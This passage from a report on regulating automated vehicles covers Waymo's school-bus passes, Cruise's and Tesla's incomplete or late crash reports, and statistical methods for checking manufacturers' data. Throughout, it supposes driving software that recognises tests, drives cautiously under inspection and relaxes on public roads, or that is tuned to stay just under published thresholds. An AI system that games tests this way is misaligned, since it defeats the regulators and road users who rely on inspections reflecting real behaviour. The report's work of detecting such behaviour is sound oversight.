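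The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile been collecting its own evidence from bus cameras that automatically record vehicles passing illegally. By 20 November, the cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, including one moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the car. The district told Waymo that at least five had happened in November, after the company said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while buses were loading and unloading, and Waymo declined.

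On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo a detailed list of questions about the Austin cases. Two days later, the company said it would file a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and according to Waymo all of them had received the corrected software by 17 November. No car had to visit a workshop. The filing mostly recorded a change Waymo had already made, but it also allowed NHTSA to hold the company to a stated remedy.

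The district recorded more illegal passes, some of them in January 2026, after every car had the corrected software. That month the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry. According to its preliminary report, a car stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Correcting the software's detection of school buses would not have prevented this pass.

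Outsiders therefore drew public attention to the problem first, with a phone in Atlanta and bus cameras in Austin. Waymo may have noticed it earlier, because it said in October that it had already made improvements, but the public record does not show when that work began. The cameras were particularly good evidence because they recorded every pass in the same way and kept working after the update. Without them, NHTSA would have had little besides Waymo's assurance that the remedy worked.

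Under the EU regulation, a company in Waymo's position would probably have had to report sooner than it did under the American order, though not necessarily after the first pass. The reporting list does not mention traffic violations, but the manufacturer would have had to tell the authorities within a month of changing its software to fix a significant and unreasonable risk. The regulation also requires automated vehicles to obey traffic rules, and the annual report must demonstrate that they do. These requirements would not help if the manufacturer had not noticed the violations.

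The Waymo case is relevant to test-conditional behaviour because reports limited to crashes would also miss a car that stopped for buses on a test track but passed them on the street. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars behaved differently because they were being tested.

### Leading indicators

Crash and injury counts are lagging indicators, which measure harm after it has happened. Leading indicators measure events that tend to precede harm, such as hard braking, close following, traffic violations and requests for remote help. These events are much more common than crashes, so a change in the software's driving shows up in them sooner.

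Two measures of closeness show what an indicator can miss. The time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, *d*/*v*. The time to collision is the same distance divided by the speed at which the car is catching up, *d*/(*v* − *u*), where *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead.

The April update is immediately visible in the time gap. But time to collision can't be calculated while both vehicles drive at 100 km/h, because the car is not catching up. If the vehicle ahead slows to 80 km/h, the time to collision is about 10 seconds at the old distance of 56 metres and 7 seconds at the new distance of 39 metres. An authority that counted only times to collision below 3 seconds would miss the change in both situations.

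The European Commission has tested such measures on recordings from SHRP2, a large American study of people driving their own cars. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to figures on GlobalAutoRegs, when a randomly chosen crash was compared with a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time, and time to collision about 83 per cent.

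These scores are good, but they come from human drivers. An automated car reacts at a different speed and makes different mistakes, so a distance that is dangerous for a human driver may be safe for software, or the reverse. Separating crashes from uneventful driving is also easier than predicting which of two software versions will crash more often. The Commission plans to extend the work to more data.

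The regimes collect leading indicators unevenly:

- **Hard braking.** California's proposals would require reports of it. Cars in the EU record when an emergency manoeuvre starts, but the reporting list has no separate entry for manoeuvres that prevent a collision.
- **Close following.** None of the regimes in the table explicitly requires routine reports of it, although the live data from Chinese trials can reveal speed patterns that go with it.
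- **Traffic violations.** California now has police notices, which depend on an officer seeing the violation. EU manufacturers have to address compliance in their annual reports.
- **Remote interventions.** EU cars record every request to a remote operator and every reply. Manufacturers have to report these exchanges only if they relate to major failures, so a wrong answer about a school bus might not qualify.

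Counts of remote interventions are also hard to compare between companies. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs distinguishes watching a fleet, giving a car information, driving it remotely and disabling its automated features. A company that reported only remote driving would seem to need far less help than one that also counted every time a car requested information.

Leading indicators can also be misleading because the same event can have different causes. A car may brake hard because it was following too closely, or because its cautious software mistook a plastic bag for a child. Manufacturers can also tune their software to an indicator, just as they can to a test. If an authority counts every deceleration above 4 metres per second squared, software that keeps its braking to 3.9 whenever it can will produce an excellent record but need more room to stop. It is safer to collect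 the full range of decelerations and gaps between vehicles than to count how often a car crosses a published threshold.

### Looking for test-conditional behaviour in the data

A manufacturer gains from software that recognises tests only if the software leaves its test mode on at least some public roads. In principle, monitoring can therefore detect any kind of test recognition, provided the data include the behaviour that changes. Investigators don't need to know in advance whether the trigger is a map, a mannequin or something a neural network has learned.

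Crash reports rarely reveal a change in how the software drives. In the April example, the shorter gap causes a collision only in a rare combination of circumstances. The cars could drive for months without encountering it, and the first crash would look like bad luck. But the fleet's typical following distance would fall within days of the update, and a chart of following distance by software version would show the drop.

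Comparing a car's behaviour on the road with its behaviour in the approval tests takes more care. The EU approval certificate already has an entry for data from the car's recorder that the assessor verified after the tests. The assessor can keep those records and later ask for the same kind of data from customers' cars. But most ordinary driving is uneventful and most tests are deliberately dangerous, so the averages would differ even if the software did not behave differently when tested. The comparison therefore has to match speed, road type, light and the kind of hazard.

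Storing detailed measurements only around collisions makes it unreliable to compare a car's braking on the street with its braking on the test track. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians who step into the road. It brakes early for 990 and late for ten, and hits two of those ten. If only a collision triggers detailed recording, the investigator gets two recordings, both of late braking. Without detailed data on the other 998 encounters, the investigator cannot tell whether the car usually brakes later on the street than it did on the track. Recording near misses would add some of the other late cases, but a fair comparison also needs a random sample of encounters that the car handled well.

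An authority could ask for this comparison in the annual report. For each software version, the manufacturer would supply the distributions of following distances, braking rates and clearances to pedestrians, both from the approval tests and from randomly chosen trips in similar conditions. An assessor who found a persistent difference would know which scenario to repeat on a closed street and which conditions to vary there. The difference would not prove that the software recognises tests, because the traffic may have differed in a way the matching missed.

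## Checking the manufacturer's reports against independent evidence

Most of the data for such a comparison would come from the manufacturer, which may have lost or omitted the relevant part. In each of the three American cases below, a company's account of crashes was incomplete or late, and evidence from other sources helped supply the missing information.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

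Cruise had to report to NHTSA within a day and again after ten days, describing what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, both reports left out everything after the first stop, and Cruise did not report the dragging until 3 November. But before the first report arrived, NHTSA had already received a video that showed the dragging, so anyone who compared the two could have seen that the report was incomplete.

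Cruise said its staff had meant to play officials the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, according to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on a law firm's report that Cruise published. Fortune (2024) reported that the law firm criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach". However, the firm did not conclude that Cruise had misled regulators on purpose, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

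Cruise later admitted more than that. Prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise made this admission to avoid a trial, but a bad connection cannot explain what was missing from two written reports.

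Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 and a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them. The consent order also required reports every 90 days on software updates, distance driven in each postal district and known traffic violations, including those that police had not ticketed. An authority could use these data to check whether driving changed after an update. But General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so the reports never covered a large fleet.

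### Tesla's late crash reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025). Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. NHTSA (2025) noted that Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and others over time. Tesla said the cause was a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

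NHTSA's first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists more than 120 reports that may have been late. In a revised letter of October 2025, NHTSA asked whether faulty communication parts in the cars had kept Tesla from learning of crashes. It also asked how Tesla handles complaints that its own data do not confirm, and why the company had not reported a crash that killed four people and had been described in a newspaper.

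The time limit for reporting starts only when the company learns of a crash, so a company with poor data collection can report very late without breaking the rule. NHTSA therefore asked for the date Tesla first heard of each crash. The sources Tesla had listed for some reports included employees, customers' requests for their own data, and the National Transportation Safety Board.

A separate investigation into crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility also raised doubts about Tesla's reporting. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects when the cameras cannot see properly. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying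 relevant crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

In January 2026, Tesla complained that answering several NHTSA investigations at once was "unduly burdensome", according to Electrek (2026). Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) reported that the inquiry into late reports was still open in late April. No finding or penalty seems to have been made public since. The published evidence shows that reports were late, but not that Tesla deliberately held them back.

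### The missing data in the Benavides case

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

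Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that, immediately after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected. Tesla's server confirmed receiving it, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla later told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot.

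In October 2024, the hacker known as green, who had also found the ANCAP label in Tesla's code, examined a copy of the car's memory for the lawyers. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the server's confirmation.

Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. He said it had no reason to, because the data proved that an attentive driver could have reacted in time. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database, but Tesla also said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the servers held more than one copy.

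The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it. Electrek reports that in October 2025 she also sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, which is hard to reconcile with her earlier finding.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Virginia Business. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla in the case, lists it as pending.

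The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle 170 feet away and a pedestrian 116 feet away, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. This did not settle what the car should have done. The plaintiffs argued that it should have warned McGee. Tesla (2025) replied that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot brake or steer. It added that McGee was pressing the accelerator. An investigator who finds a pedestrian detection in a car's records therefore needs to know which software made it and whether that software could act on it.

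Investigators should copy a crashed car's memory before anyone turns on its computers, because starting them can trigger updates that overwrite evidence. They should also immediately ask the manufacturer for any data the car uploaded. The engineer Philip Koopman explains in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a crashed Tesla sends the company data, including whether Autopilot was on. Independent recovery of this data may become rarer. Green says Tesla has restricted access so much that he could not extract it after a crash today.

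### Police, hospital and insurance records

Police record crashes whether or not the manufacturer does, so an authority can compare their list with the company's, although neither will be complete. In 2023, NHTSA researchers led by Lawrence Blincoe estimated that American police never receive reports of about 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure somebody. Officers may also have to rely on the driver to tell them whether driver assistance was on. Hospital records describe injuries better and include some people whose crashes the police missed, but they rarely identify the car.

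Comparing two incomplete lists of crashes gives an estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose a company reports 80 crashes in a city, the police record 50, and 40 are on both lists. The company has reported 40 of the 50 crashes on the police list, or 80 per cent. If it has also reported 80 per cent of all crashes, there were about 100. The two lists together contain 90, so about ten are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because serious crashes tend to appear on both lists, which makes the company's reporting look more complete than it is.

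Insurance claims are useful because the injured person or the owner of the damaged car files them. In December 2024, Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues published what was then the largest insurance study of Waymo's robotaxis, covering 25.3 million driverless miles. They counted nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would have generated about 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86 and 90 per cent fewer.

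Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. With two injury claims observed, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be as high as seven, which is still 72 per cent below 26. But employees of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re wrote the study together, so it was not independent of Waymo. To verify the result, an authority could get the claims from insurers and check the mileage against odometer readings.

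In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 56.7 million miles of driving by the company's cars and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the company's own reports to NHTSA, so the study cannot be used to check those reports.

Neither study compares Waymo's driving on the road with its driving during tests. A fleet could be much safer than human drivers and still drive more cautiously during inspections. Insurance claims also exclude close calls, and they often arrive too late to reveal a problem with the latest software.

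### Video, complaints and instrumented cars

Bystanders can record dangerous driving that causes no crash, as they did with Waymo and the school bus in Atlanta. In September 2026, somebody petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones and linked to three videos. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

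An investigator can estimate a car's speed from a video by timing it between two landmarks. A car that takes 2.0 seconds to pass between two lamp posts 30 metres apart is travelling at 54 km/h. If the timing could be wrong by 0.2 seconds either way, the speed is between 49 and 60 km/h. A video rarely shows which software version was driving. People are also more likely to post a video of a violation than of an uneventful trip, so an investigator can use posted videos to prove that a violation happened but not to estimate how often violations happen.

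Complaints have the same weakness, but they can be numerous. When NHTSA investigated traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, it had 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 of the company's crash reports. An authority relying on crash reports alone would have missed most of these cases. The small number of company reports does not suggest concealment, because Tesla had to report only crashes.

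The authority can get the most precise evidence from cars it buys and equips itself. A separate satellite receiver, accelerometer and distance sensor can record speed, braking and following distance without using the car's own data. The authority can compare these measurements with the manufacturer's records of the same trips. If its instruments record 40 hard-braking events and the manufacturer's log contains 31, almost a quarter are missing. But the authority can afford only a few cars, and the manufacturer may discover which ones they are.

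### Insiders

An employee may know why a company changed its software or left an event out of a report, which outside measurements cannot reveal. The United States has offered rewards for such information since Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act in 2015. Employees and contractors of manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money the government collects if their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The law covers safety defects and breaches of reporting duties. If the company has an internal reporting channel that protects whistleblowers from retaliation, they usually have to use it first, unless, for example, they reasonably fear retaliation anyway.

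In November 2021, NHTSA paid its first award, more than $24 million, to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer. He had told the agency in 2016 that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Awards are available only when the penalty exceeds $1 million. If an insider had revealed Cruise's omission and qualified, the $1.5 million civil penalty would have led to an award of between $150,000 and $450,000, a modest sum for somebody risking a career.

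Insiders also go to the press. In 2023, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on about 100 gigabytes of leaked Tesla files, which included more than 2,400 customer complaints about sudden acceleration and more than 1,500 about braking problems. A former technician, Lukasz Krupski, later identified himself as a source. Tesla accused a disgruntled former employee of stealing data. Because the complaints are customers' own accounts, an investigator would still have to establish how the cars had behaved.

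### How much driving a comparison needs

Deaths are too rare to be much use for checking a new software version. If the fatality rate is *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3.0. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*, a fleet must therefore drive about 3.0/*r* miles without a death.

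In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance is about 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about twelve and a half years. If one person dies along the way, it rises to about 435 million miles. A substantial software update can also make the miles driven before it less relevant.

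More frequent events need much less driving. For two groups that drive equal distances, with event rates *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub>, the distance needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.84 × (*λ*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>) / (*λ*<sub>1</sub> − *λ*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The factor 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If the two groups have hard-braking rates of 1.0 and 1.5 events per 1,000 km, the formula gives 7.84 × 2.5 / 0.25 = 78.4 thousand kilometres of driving in each group. The investigator would expect about 78 events in the first group and 118 in the second.

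| Events compared | Rates per 1,000 km | Distance in each group | Time per group for 1,000 cars at 200 km a day | Time per group for 10 cars at 400 km a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, threefold difference | 1.0 and 3.0 | 7,840 km | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Hard braking, smaller difference | 1.0 and 1.5 | 78,400 km | 9 hours | 20 days |
| Crashes a thousand times rarer | 0.001 and 0.0015 | 78.4 million km | 13 months | 54 years |

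Ten instrumented cars could therefore detect the smaller difference in hard braking in about six weeks. Detecting the difference in crashes requires data from the whole fleet, which the authority must get from the manufacturer or from police and insurance records.

The formula assumes that events happen independently, but one badly marked roadworks site can cause dozens of hard-braking events in a week. If such clustering doubles the variance of the counts, the investigator needs twice the distance.

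### Making the comparison fair

A difference between inspection weeks and ordinary weeks may come entirely from where the cars drove. Suppose a fleet brakes hard 2.0 times per 1,000 km in cities and 0.5 times on motorways, whether or not anyone is inspecting it. If it drives 20 per cent of its distance in cities during the inspection and 60 per cent in ordinary weeks, its overall rate is 0.8 during the inspection and 1.4 in ordinary weeks. Comparing the rates separately for cities and motorways removes the difference.

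The investigator should also match trips by weather, light, traffic density and software version, ideally comparing the same stretches of road at the same time of day. The investigator should match only conditions that the software does not control. If the software follows other vehicles more closely outside tests, comparing only trips with equal following distances would hide that difference.

Manufacturers often send updates to some cars before others, which allows another comparison. If following distance falls in each group on the day it receives the update, but stays the same in cars still waiting, a change in the weather cannot explain the fall. In the April example, the gap would drop from 2 seconds to 1.4 in one group after another.

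A sudden change without a recorded update also deserves attention, because the manufacturer may have changed a setting remotely or assigned more staff to assist the cars. A relaxation soon after the approval tests would be especially suspicious, though the manufacturer might have waited for approval before making a planned change.

To find out whether expecting an inspection affects following distance, the authority can choose inspection days at random. For example, it could draw 20 of the next 40 working days and tell the company that inspectors will visit on those days, while roadside cameras measure following distance on all 40. Because the days are drawn at random, any differences in traffic and weather between the two sets of days are due to chance. If the daily average normally has a standard deviation of about 0.1 seconds, a difference of 0.1 seconds between the two sets would be about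 three times its standard error, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

The authority can also compare streets near a test site with similar streets elsewhere. A change in behaviour at an exact map boundary, where the road and traffic stay the same, would be harder to explain innocently than a difference between two neighbourhoods.

### Explanations that remain after matching

Traffic can differ in ways nobody recorded. A school holiday may remove children from a street without changing the number of cars on it, and other drivers may behave better when they see a marked inspection vehicle. Choosing days at random addresses the effect of holidays, but drivers could still react to a marked vehicle, so inspectors should use ordinary cars.

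The company may also prepare for a visit without changing its software. It might clean the sensors, send out its newest cars or put experienced remote assistants on duty. Investigators should therefore compare maintenance records and staff rotas as well as software versions.

Familiarity with a place is harder to separate from test recognition. A company may have driven around a test site hundreds of times and have better maps and more training data for those streets. The investigator can compare how the cars drive there with how they drive on equally familiar streets where nobody expects an inspection. If they drive equally well on both, familiarity is the more likely explanation.

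Recording methods may change too. A new software version might count braking as hard only at 4 metres per second squared or more, instead of 3, which would lower the number of recorded events even if the cars braked as before. The authority can avoid this by applying one definition to the raw measurements or to data from its own instruments.

An apparent improvement after an update can also be due to chance. Companies often update software after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the update. Searching through many indicators can also turn up chance differences. With 20 independent indicators and no real differences, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Investigators should choose their main indicator before looking at the data, then check any surprising result using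 data from new trips.
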